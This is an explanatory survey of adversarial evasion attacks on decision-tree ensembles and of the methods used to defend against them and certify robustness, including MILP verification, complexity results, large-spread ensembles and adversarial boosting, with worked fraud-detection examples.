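# Adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences for tree-based classifiers, and the guarantees they give

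## How are tree-based classifiers fooled, and what does a certificate promise?

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, each on a single feature, such as whether a payment is below a certain amount or whether a web address exceeds a certain length. A single tree is seldom accurate enough, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble, usually a random forest or a set of gradient-boosted trees. Deep learning has not displaced these models on tabular data. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, list health care and finance among the sensitive fields that still use them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, add fraud and malware detection, where someone stands to gain directly from a wrong classification.

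Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a tree ensemble misclassify it, and since 2016 researchers have proposed several kinds of defence. Adversarial training adds attacked copies of the training examples, with their true labels, to the training data. Robust splitting chooses each test in a tree by its score after the attacker has moved the training points. Certified training directly reduces the worst-case loss, or a provable upper bound on it. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with one that returns the class the original predicts most often under random noise. These methods differ in how much robustness they add and whether it comes with a proof.

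### How a tree ensemble predicts

A toy fraud detector uses two features, the amount of a card payment and the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its first tree tests whether the amount is below 0.50. If so, it returns −2 when the distance is below 0.80 and +1 otherwise. If not, it returns −1 when the distance is below 0.30 and +2 otherwise. The tree's four end points are its leaves, and positive values indicate fraud. A payment with amount 0.52 and distance 0.40 lands in the leaf with value +2.

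We now add two decision stumps, which are trees with only one test. One returns −1 if the distance is below 0.60 and +1 otherwise. The other returns −1 if the amount is below 0.45 and +0.5 otherwise. The same payment gets −1 from the distance stump and +0.5 from the amount stump.

A boosted ensemble adds the leaf values and compares the sum with a threshold, normally zero. Here the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5, so the prediction is fraud. A random forest uses the majority vote of its trees (or, in some software, the average of their probabilities), and here the vote is two to one for fraud.

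The two kinds of ensemble also differ in training. A forest grows its trees independently, each on a random resample of the data. Boosting grows them in sequence, each new tree correcting the sum so far. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses a version in which a training example with label *y* (+1 or −1) and current sum *F* gets the weight exp(−*yF*) when the next tree is fitted. A fraudulent payment (label +1) that scores +1.5 therefore gets a weight of 0.22, while one that scores −1.5 gets about 4.5, so the misclassified payment has more influence on the next tree.

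Ordinary training builds each tree greedily. At each node, it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates the classes by some score. The usual scores do not depend on how far the training points lie from the threshold.

### Why a small change is enough

Trees can be fooled because they ignore how far a value lies from a threshold. The toy payment is only 0.02 above the first tree's threshold. Lowering the amount from 0.52 to 0.49 changes that tree's output from +2 to −2. The stumps' outputs don't change, so the sum drops from +1.5 to −2.5, and the forest's vote flips as well. Such a small change in the amount would have moved a linear model's score only slightly.

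Real ensembles have hundreds of trees and far more thresholds, many of them badly placed. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of ordinary boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, with values of 0 or 1. The model had thresholds very close to both values, so a faint grey tint is enough to push a pixel across one.

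Chen and colleagues found that the changes that fooled boosted models with 200 trees looked like imperceptible noise. They therefore reject the belief that trees are safer than neural networks because their output is not smooth and a person can sometimes read their rules. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had already found tree ensembles the most brittle of the models they tested.

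### What the attacker may do

An evasion attack makes a trained classifier err by changing its input. Tampering with the training data is a different problem. Any statement about robustness needs a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. The defender usually defines this set with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget, ε, which caps that size.

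Suppose the attacker moves the toy payment from (0.52, 0.40) to (0.49, 0.36), a change of −0.03 in the first feature and −0.04 in the second. The size of this change is different under each of the four common norms.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many features change | 2 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line length of the change | 0.05 |
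| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.04 |

This change is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 but exceeds an ℓ2 budget of the same size. The gap between the two norms widens with the number of features, because an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move every feature by the full ε. On an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits a change of ℓ2 length 2.8. The ℓ0 norm limits how many features change but not how far, so it suits modelling an attacker who can rewrite a few fields completely. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ℓ∞ norm is useless for yes-or-no features, since any change has size 1.

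The size of a budget also depends on how the features are scaled. A budget of 0.3 is enormous for pixels that run from 0 to 1, but may be modest if the unit is standard deviations. According to Gerlach and colleagues, earlier work chose budgets more or less arbitrarily for each data set. They instead choose the ε at which the best possible attack reduces an undefended random forest's accuracy by a tenth.

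A realistic threat model may also prevent the attacker from changing some features. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) studies detectors of network attacks and lets the attacker alter 42 of 82 features, roughly those describing what the attacker's own machine sends and when. The victim's replies and the protocol flags stay fixed. Even so, most of the altered records break some arithmetic identity, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, so no real traffic could have produced them. Allowing unrealistic changes is a bigger problem for attacks than for proofs, because an attack that relies on them may be impossible in practice, while a proof that covers them still covers the realistic changes.

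### Why a zero gradient is no evidence of robustness

The standard attack on a neural network uses the gradient, which measures how the model's score responds to a tiny change in each feature. The attack takes a step in the most damaging direction and repeats. This doesn't work on a tree ensemble, because the thresholds divide the input space into box-shaped cells, and all inputs in one cell reach the same leaves and get the same score. For example, changing the toy payment's amount from 0.52 to 0.521 leaves the sum at +1.5. The gradient is therefore zero inside every cell and undefined at the thresholds.

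The wrong answer is still only about 0.02 away from the payment, but an evaluator who runs only a gradient-based attack will see it fail and may conclude that the model is robust. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show how large that mistake can be. They trained XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, to spot phishing addresses, and averaged its accuracy under attack over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, average accuracy was 0.980, compared with 0.981 under no attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that hurt accuracy, it was 0.362. ZOO was no more effective with ten times as many steps. Across four security data sets and five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

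Neural-network research had met the same problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were useless to the attacker. Adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Those defences had spoiled their gradients through some added component. A tree ensemble has no useful gradient to begin with, so any tree ensemble, defended or not, can falsely appear robust when tested with gradient-based attacks.

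Attacks that don't use gradients work well. The score is constant within a cell, so an attacker who can see the model only needs to find the closest cell that gives the wrong answer. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from a misclassified point, which may be far from the original input. It then checks the neighbouring cells that differ in the leaf of a single tree, moves to the misclassified one closest to the original input, and repeats until no such move brings it closer.

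An attacker who sees only the predicted label can also fool these classifiers. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) pick a direction, move the input along it until the label changes, and locate the crossing point by binary search. They then adjust the direction slightly and check whether the crossing point is closer. The distance to the crossing point can guide the search because it usually varies smoothly with the direction, whereas the label changes abruptly. Using about 30,000 queries, the attack found small input changes that fooled boosted trees whose accuracy on MNIST was 98%.

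Successful attacks can still differ greatly in how large a change they need to fool a model. Zhang and colleagues measured the average ℓ∞ change each method needed on ordinary boosted trees for MNIST. The true minimum, found by an exact but slow computation, was 0.014, less than four of the 255 grey levels. Their own leaf search needed 0.029, and two label-only attacks needed 0.117 and 0.195. With a budget of 0.05, an evaluator using only the label-only attacks would probably have judged many images robust when a change well below that budget could flip their labels.

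Random noise is an even weaker test, because a classifier's behaviour under typical disturbances is a poor guide to its behaviour in the worst case. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on N-BaIoT, a data set of device traffic, an optimised attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.50 fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random noise with the same budget.

### Certified, robust and attacked accuracy

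If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. A certificate shows this for one input at a time, by proving that no change to that input within the threat model alters the classifier's prediction. The proof holds however much the attacker knows about the model.

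In an invented example, a classifier gets 95 of 100 test inputs right when nobody interferes. An attack turns 15 of those into errors, so the attacked accuracy is 80%. A proof method then certifies 62 of the correctly classified inputs, so the certified accuracy is 62%. That leaves 18 inputs that the attack did not break and the proof method did not certify. Of these, 8 are safe, and a better attack would break the other 10. The robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every allowed change, is therefore 70%.

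The order never varies:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Valid proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, because they may miss some safe inputs but never cover one that an allowed change can break. Attacks give an upper bound, since they can break only vulnerable inputs and may miss some of those. Papers often report error instead of accuracy, which reverses the bounds, so Andriushchenko and Hein describe attacks as giving lower bounds on the robust error and proofs as giving upper bounds.

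Certified accuracy can be well below robust accuracy, so a missing certificate does not show that an input is vulnerable. For ordinary boosted trees on a diabetes data set with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Andriushchenko and Hein's figures work out to 77.3% accuracy on unchanged inputs, 44.8% robust accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy by a quick bound. On the 2s and 6s, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 10.4% and the quick bound certified no inputs.

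An exact method, given time to finish, either finds a successful attack or proves that none exists. Zaro first attacked a random forest and an XGBoost model with searches, one of which tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. Both models still detected more than 99% of the malicious traffic. Zaro then posed the attack as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. At the largest budget, which multiplies a typical feature by about five, the solver certified at least 98.8% of the malicious records for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Across all the runs, it ran out of time or returned an answer that failed on the real model for only 49 records.

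These figures seem to conflict with those of Rajhans and Khawarev, whose random forest fell to almost zero accuracy on one intrusion data set once the budget passed 0.167 standard deviations. The comparison is loose because the data and scoring differ, but Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacker change every feature, which Zaro did not. Zaro guesses, but does not test, that many of the trees' splits use features outside the attacker's control. If so, the certificates would no longer hold once an attacker could influence the victim's replies.

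A certificate also does not cover unfamiliar inputs. The proofs apply only to inputs near known attacks, and a new attack can lie anywhere. When Zaro left a family of network attacks out of the training data, average detection of the missing family was 76.2% for the forest and 40.2% for XGBoost.

### Making a model robust and proving that it is

Zaro's forest and XGBoost model were trained without any defence, and the proof came afterwards from a solver. Making a model more robust is therefore separate from proving that it is robust. Adversarial training may make a model considerably more robust, but a certificate still requires running a verifier on the finished trees. A training method can also make proofs easier to obtain, so that certified accuracy rises much faster than robust accuracy. To show that a defence adds robustness, one has to compare the defended model with an undefended one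 under the same threat model, using exact values or at least equally strong attacks and proofs.

Certificates by themselves are also easy to get. A fraud detector that labels every payment legitimate has one for every input, at any budget, because no change to the input can alter its label. If 99 payments in 100 are legitimate, its certified accuracy is 99% even though it catches no fraud.

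## How can the robustness of a tree ensemble be proved?

The score of a tree ensemble is constant within each cell of the input space, so in principle one could certify an input by checking every cell within the attacker's budget, but there are usually far too many. If an attacker can push each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image across one threshold, there are 2^784 combinations. A practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

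### Finding an attack is NP-complete

No known method of proving robustness is fast for every tree ensemble, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that deciding whether there is an input to which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is the input itself, which can be checked by running it through the trees. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. If any one of them had a polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), every problem in NP would have one too. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

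The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues turn any such problem into a tree ensemble:

- Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
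- Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another.
- The leaf that corresponds to a false clause gets minus the total number of clauses, and every other leaf gets +1.

For example, the clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂" is false only if x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false, so exactly one path through its tree leads to the bad leaf. With 13 clauses, an input that makes all of them true scores +13. If one clause is false, its tree contributes −13 and the other twelve contribute at most +12, so the total is −1 or lower. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast way of finding such inputs would also be a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

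This construction sets no limit on how far the attacker may change the input. Adding a budget does not remove the difficulty, because the question is unchanged if the budget is large enough to reach every combination of true and false.

A successful attack is quick to check, but no known type of robustness certificate is always both short and quick to check.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, though. Ordinary training doesn't produce trees that encode logic puzzles, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles it does produce may be easy to attack in practice. They therefore built and tested an exact method.

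### The attack as a mixed-integer linear program

One method writes the attacker's task as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and solves it with a general-purpose solver. The toy fraud detector consists of a two-level tree and two stumps, with leaf values given here for the lower side of each split first. The tree splits the amount at 0.50. Below that, it splits the distance at 0.80 (−2 and +1), and above it, at 0.30 (−1 and +2). One stump splits the distance at 0.60 (−1 and +1), and the other splits the amount at 0.45 (−1 and +0.5). The payment has amount 0.52 and distance 0.40, so it scores 2 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5.

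The program has a binary variable for each distinct threshold, equal to 1 if the altered payment's value is below that threshold. These variables are a₄₅ and a₅₀ for the amount, and d₃₀, d₆₀ and d₈₀ for the distance. The program also has a variable for each leaf of the first tree, L₁ to L₄, equal to 1 if the altered payment reaches that leaf.

Some settings of these variables make no sense. An amount below 0.45 is also below 0.50, for instance, so the program needs constraints that keep the thresholds of each feature in order:

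a₄₅ ≤ a₅₀ and d₃₀ ≤ d₆₀ ≤ d₈₀

Further constraints tie the leaves to the tests that lead to them:

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ = 1

L₁ + L₂ = a₅₀ = 1 − (L₃ + L₄)

L₁ ≤ d₈₀ ≤ 1 − L₂

L₃ ≤ d₃₀ ≤ 1 − L₄

The first line requires the payment to reach exactly one leaf. The second requires it to be in the left half of the tree exactly when the amount is below 0.50. The last two lines are one-way implications. For example, a payment in leaf L₁ must have a distance below 0.80, but a payment with a distance below 0.80 need not be in L₁, because it may be in the other half of the tree.

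A stump's output follows directly from its single test, so the two stumps contribute 1 − 2d₆₀ and 0.5 − 1.5a₄₅. The attack succeeds if the total is no longer positive:

−2L₁ + L₂ − L₃ + 2L₄ + (1 − 2d₆₀) + (0.5 − 1.5a₄₅) ≤ 0

What remains is the objective, the size of the change. An attacker who wants to get past a threshold has no reason to go further than just beyond it, so the threshold variables determine the cheapest change to each feature:

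change in amount = 0.02a₅₀ + 0.05a₄₅

change in distance = 0.10d₃₀ + 0.20(1 − d₆₀) + 0.20(1 − d₈₀)

Under the ℓ1 norm the solver minimises the sum of the two. Under ℓ∞ it minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as each of them. The ℓ0 and ℓ2 norms only need different coefficients.

For this payment, the smallest successful ℓ∞ attack lowers the amount by 0.02, to just under 0.50, which brings the score to −2.5. If the amount stays above 0.50, the smallest successful attack lowers the distance by 0.10, to just under 0.30. The payment is therefore robust only to changes of up to 0.02 per feature.

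The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the size of any attack. It then picks a variable and splits the problem into the case where that variable is 0 and the case where it is 1. It discards any case whose lower bound is larger than the smallest attack found so far, so it does not try every combination. Even if the solver runs out of time, a lower bound above the budget is a certificate of robustness.

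Kantchelian and colleagues also set up the program so that the solver has few variables to branch on. The leaf variables don't have to be declared as integers, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the threshold variables are integers.

A MILP can include constraints on which inputs are possible. Data sets often represent a category with K yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is on, and a single linear equation ensures that the altered input satisfies this rule. Fixing the features that the attacker cannot change is even easier. Each such constraint rules out some attacks, so it can only increase the number of inputs that the solver certifies.

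The program's size grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster. Gerlach and colleagues found in 2025 that verification time rose exponentially with model size, ranging from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds on their data sets.

### Two cheaper certificates

Andriushchenko and Hein showed in 2019 that no solver is needed when every tree is a stump and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. Such an attacker can move each feature by up to ε whatever happens to the others. Each stump looks at only one feature, so the attacker's problem falls apart into a separate problem for each feature. With *y* for the true label (+1 or −1) and *F* for the ensemble's score, the lowest value of *yF* that the attacker can reach is:

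min *yF* = sum over features of (lowest total, within ε, of *y* times the outputs of that feature's stumps)

If this is positive, the input is robust, and if not, an attack exists. Finding the lowest total for one feature is easy, because its stumps' thresholds divide the range from *x* − ε to *x* + ε into a few intervals on which the total is constant. A verifier sorts the thresholds and checks each interval once, which takes time proportional to T log T for T stumps. For the MNIST image with one threshold in reach per pixel, the verifier checks two intervals for each of 784 pixels instead of 2^784 combinations.

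Deeper trees mix several features, so this decomposition no longer works. For them, Andriushchenko and Hein use a lower bound that treats each tree separately. A verifier finds every leaf that some allowed change can reach, takes the worst one in each tree, and adds up these worst values:

min over changes of (sum over trees of *y* × output) ≥ sum over trees of (min over changes of *y* × output)

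If the right-hand side is positive, the input is certified as robust. The check takes one pass over the leaves. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the check is inconclusive, because the worst leaves of two trees may require incompatible changes to the input.

For example, suppose an input has a single feature, x = 0.5, its true class is positive, and ε = 0.1, so the attacker can change x to any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Stump A returns +2 if x is under 0.55 and −1 otherwise. Stump B returns +2 if x is at least 0.45 and −1 otherwise.

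| Altered value of x | Stump A | Stump B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to just under 0.45 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.55 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The attacker can make either stump return −1, so the tree-by-tree bound is −1 − 1 = −2, which is too low to prove robustness. But the attacker can't fool both stumps at once, because fooling A requires raising x and fooling B requires lowering it. The exact minimum is the lowest sum in the table, +1, which is positive, so the input is robust.

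This is the quick bound that failed to certify some robust inputs in the diabetes data, and conflicts of this kind caused all of those failures. These conflicts are common in ordinary ensembles, whose trees tend to reuse the same informative features with similar thresholds.

### Why the norm matters

The stump method assumes that the attacker has a separate budget for each feature. Under most other norms, the features share one budget. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how sharing a budget affects the difficulty of proving robustness.

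For example, an ensemble of three stumps, each splitting on a different feature, might give an input a score of +3.5. Moving the first feature across its threshold takes a change of 0.06 and lowers the score by 3. Moving either of the other two across its threshold takes a change of 0.05 and lowers the score by 2.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10, the attacker crosses all three thresholds and the score falls to −3.5. Under an ℓ0 budget, the distances don't matter, so the attacker changes the features with the largest effect. Changing one feature lowers the score to +0.5, and changing two lowers it to −1.5. For an ensemble of T stumps on d features, a verifier finds the largest drop each feature can cause, sorts the drops and adds up as many of the largest as the budget allows. This gives an exact answer in O(T + d log d) time.

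With an ℓ1 budget of 0.10, the attacker cannot cross all three thresholds. Changing the first feature lowers the score most per unit of change, but crossing its threshold uses 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 is too little to cross either of the others, so the score stays positive, at +0.5. The best attack is to leave the first feature unchanged and cross the other two thresholds, which uses the budget exactly and gives −0.5.

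This is the knapsack problem, an NP-complete problem in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Wang and colleagues prove that any knapsack problem can be written as a verification problem for a stump ensemble. An item of weight *w* and value *v* becomes a feature whose threshold lies *w*^(1/p) away and whose stump lowers the score by *v*. The ℓp norm adds up the *p*-th powers of the changes, so the weights add up as they do in the bag. Complete verification, which gives a correct yes or no for every input, is therefore NP-complete for stump ensembles under every norm strictly between ℓ0 and ℓ∞, including ℓ1 and ℓ2.

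| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and others between | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Stump ensemble | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| General tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to verify under any norm because each leaf corresponds to one box in the input space. A verifier measures the distance from the input to every box with the wrong label and checks whether the smallest distance exceeds the perturbation budget.

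For the hard stump cases, Wang and colleagues give an approximate method based on the usual algorithm for knapsack problems. It divides the budget into small steps and goes through the features one at a time, recording the lowest score the attacker can reach for each amount spent. It rounds in the attacker's favour, so its certificates are valid, but it fails to certify some robust inputs. Smaller steps reduce the number of these failures but take longer to compute.

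The tree-by-tree bound is also valid under these norms, but it is looser than under ℓ∞ because it allows the attacker the full budget on every tree separately. In the ℓ1 example, it gives −3.5, the value if the attacker could cross all three thresholds, but the true minimum is −0.5.

### Faster verifiers for general ensembles

Methods between the tree-by-tree bound and a full MILP can account for some of the conflicts. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) treats the leaves as points in a graph and joins two leaves of different trees if some allowed input reaches both. A set of leaves, one from each tree, then corresponds to a real cell of the input space if every pair is joined, and an exact verifier goes through all such sets. With K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d features, this takes the smaller of O(n^K) and O((2Kn)^d) steps. The second expression is polynomial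 when d is small and fixed, so verifying a detector with two features stays tractable however many trees it has.

A verifier can use the same approach to tighten a bound gradually. It merges the trees in small groups, resolves the conflicts within each group exactly, and adds up the groups' worst values. Groups of one tree give the tree-by-tree bound, and a single group containing all the trees gives the exact answer. In the example with stumps A and B, grouping the two is enough to certify the input. Wang and colleagues later extended this method from ℓ∞ to the other norms.

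*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents Veritas, which searches for the worst combination of leaves while narrowing an upper and a lower bound on the ensemble's output, so it can stop early with a usable answer. In the paper's tests, Veritas was slower than a competing method on some problems and more than 1,000 times faster on others. Small ensembles of shallow trees were the easiest to verify. Ranzato and Zanella's SILVA, published the same year, runs whole boxes of inputs through the trees at once and is exact for ℓ∞ perturbations.

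*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) and a 2025 verifier by Ahmad and colleagues deal with sensitivity, a related property that concerns how changes to particular features can affect an ensemble's output.

All of these exact methods still face an NP-complete problem, so each can get stuck on some models.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) changes the model instead of the verifier. It uses large-spread ensembles, in which any two trees that test the same feature have thresholds more than 2ε apart, for a given budget ε. This spacing rules out the conflicts between trees that make verification hard.

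The condition uses 2ε because an attacker can move a feature with value x anywhere from x − ε to x + ε, an interval of length 2ε. If different trees' thresholds on that feature are more than 2ε apart, the interval cannot contain thresholds from two trees. Stumps A and B fail the condition because their thresholds are 0.10 apart and 2ε is 0.20. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart because a single tree is easy to check.

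In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees never interfere, because they change different features. The attacker can find the smallest change that makes each tree misclassify the input, then combine these changes. Calzavara and colleagues apply this to forests that decide by majority vote, with equal votes for all trees. The attacker's best plan is then to target the trees that need the smallest changes until a majority misclassify the input.

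Suppose a forest has five trees, all of which classify the input correctly. An attacker can fool three of them by changing a different feature for each, by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while the other two require larger changes. Fooling three trees is enough to change the forest's prediction, and the combined change has size 0.03 under ℓ∞, about 0.037 under ℓ2 and 0.06 under ℓ1. With a budget of 0.04, the attack succeeds under the first two norms but fails under ℓ1. Since no smaller change fools a majority, the input is robust under ℓ1 at this budget.

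The verifier gives an exact answer for every norm. It makes one pass over the trees and does one sort, which takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total.

Ordinary training does not produce such forests, and pruning a large forest to keep only trees that are compatible with one another is difficult. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard. In their experiments, any two trees broke the condition, because the trees all relied on the same few important features and often used identical thresholds.

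Their training algorithm therefore combines pruning with moving the thresholds. It trains several times as many trees as it needs and starts with one picked at random. It then repeatedly takes the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features, and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until no conflicts remain. If this takes too many rounds, it discards the tree and tries another. For larger forests, it helps to divide the features into groups and build a smaller forest on each, since trees that share no features cannot conflict.

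Moving thresholds away from the values fitted to the training data can reduce accuracy. The table gives results for forests of 101 trees at the largest ℓ∞ budget on each data set. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, here T-shirts and dresses, REWEMA is a malware data set, and Webspam is for detecting spam pages. Some results are ranges because SILVA, which checked the ordinary forests, could not determine within a second whether some inputs were robust.

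| Data set and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA, 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam, 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the images, the large-spread forests are more robust than even the most favourable estimate for the ordinary forests, so the gain does not come only from easier proofs. The loss of accuracy is much larger on the two security data sets. On Webspam, the large-spread forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of robust accuracy. On REWEMA, Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forest relied less on a few informative numerical features and more on categorical ones. Small changes cannot flip a categorical feature, which helps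 to explain why the forest became more robust but less accurate.

On the MNIST test set of about 4,200 images, SILVA took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled only two more of these. The new verifier decided every image for the large-spread forest in 129 seconds in total.

### Extending the idea to boosted trees

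Boosted trees do not have equal votes, so an attacker may have to choose between a tree that is easy to fool but barely affects the sum and one that is harder to fool but decisive. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice disappears for large-spread ensembles under ℓ∞, because attacking one tree uses up none of the budget for the others. The attacker can move the input into the worst reachable leaf of every tree at once. Andriushchenko and Hein's tree-by-tree bound makes the same calculation, so it is exact for these ensembles, and it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

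Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker must split one budget across the trees, and the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. This already follows from the knapsack construction of Wang and colleagues, whose hard examples are all large-spread because each stump tests a different feature. The 2024 paper handles these norms with a knapsack algorithm that is exact when the distances are whole multiples of some small unit and otherwise rounds in the attacker's favour.

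The paper also states that verification is NP-hard under ℓ0, but this looks mistaken. Its proof starts from the problem of choosing whole numbers from a list so that they add up to a target, and it represents the number *s* by a tree with *s* features. A 30-digit number would need at least 10^29 features, so the translation does not run in polynomial time, which an NP-hardness proof requires. The paper's own ℓ0 algorithm is also evidence against this claim. It fills in a table with one row per tree and one column for each possible number of changed features. That number never needs to exceed the number of features in the data, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

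Against an ℓ0 attacker, however, the model must meet a stricter condition. Because such an attacker can change a feature by any amount, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so no two trees may share a feature.

Training is simpler than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a popular boosting program, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold for the same feature within 2ε of it, and no pruning is necessary. The program may run out of permitted splits and stop early, but this had little effect on accuracy. For ℓ∞ budgets, accuracy matched that of ordinary boosted trees to the nearest percentage point on all three data sets (97% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on MNIST and Webspam). For ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets, the largest loss was three points, on Webspam.

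Boosting probably works better under the restriction because each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors, including any that the restriction caused. In a later version of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, a large-spread boosted ensemble reached 97% accuracy and 96% robust accuracy on Webspam with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0006, compared with 85% and 82% for a large-spread forest.

The restriction can make a boosted model more or less robust. It raised robust accuracy on MNIST from at most 65% to 96% against an attacker who could change up to three pixels of an image, but lowered it on Fashion-MNIST from 72% to 66% against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the drop to the large-spread model being much smaller than the ordinary one.

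They also timed verification on 500 test inputs, using ordinary and large-spread ensembles of the same size. On Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on the ordinary model, and the new verifier took 4 seconds on the large-spread one. For ℓ0 attacks on Webspam, the MILP took 902 seconds and the new verifier took 2 seconds. But on MNIST under ℓ∞, SILVA took at most 4 seconds and was at least as fast as the new verifier. They could not explain this, but noted that particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

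The budgets in these experiments are small, at most 0.03 for MNIST under ℓ∞. Andriushchenko and Hein use 0.3 for the same images. At that budget, the thresholds that different trees use for the same pixel would have to be more than 0.6 apart. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at most two trees could test each pixel. The budget also has to be fixed before training, because an ensemble that is large-spread for one budget may not be for a larger one.

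## Does training on attacked examples make tree ensembles robust?

Large-spread ensembles are robust because of limits on where their trees may split. Adversarial training changes only the data, by adding attacked copies of the training examples.

The aim is a model *f* whose loss *L* stays small under the worst allowed change δ to each training example:

minimise over *f*: sum over examples of (max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*))

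Finding the exact highest loss that an allowed change to an input can cause (the inner maximum) is NP-hard for general tree ensembles. Adversarial training therefore uses the loss at whatever change an attack finds, so its success depends on the attack.

### Adversarial boosting

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on attacked examples and called the method adversarial boosting. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images.

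Kantchelian and colleagues began with seven undefended models: two linear classifiers, an ensemble of linear classifiers, a neural network, a support vector machine, boosted trees and a random forest. The two linear classifiers misclassified 1.5% of the test images, and the other five misclassified 0.20% to 0.25%. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would flip each model's prediction, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The boosted trees and the forest were the easiest to fool under all four. The neural network and the support vector machine may look more robust than they are, because only approximate attacks were available for them. But both tree ensembles were also easier to fool than the linear models, for which the smallest changes were computed exactly.

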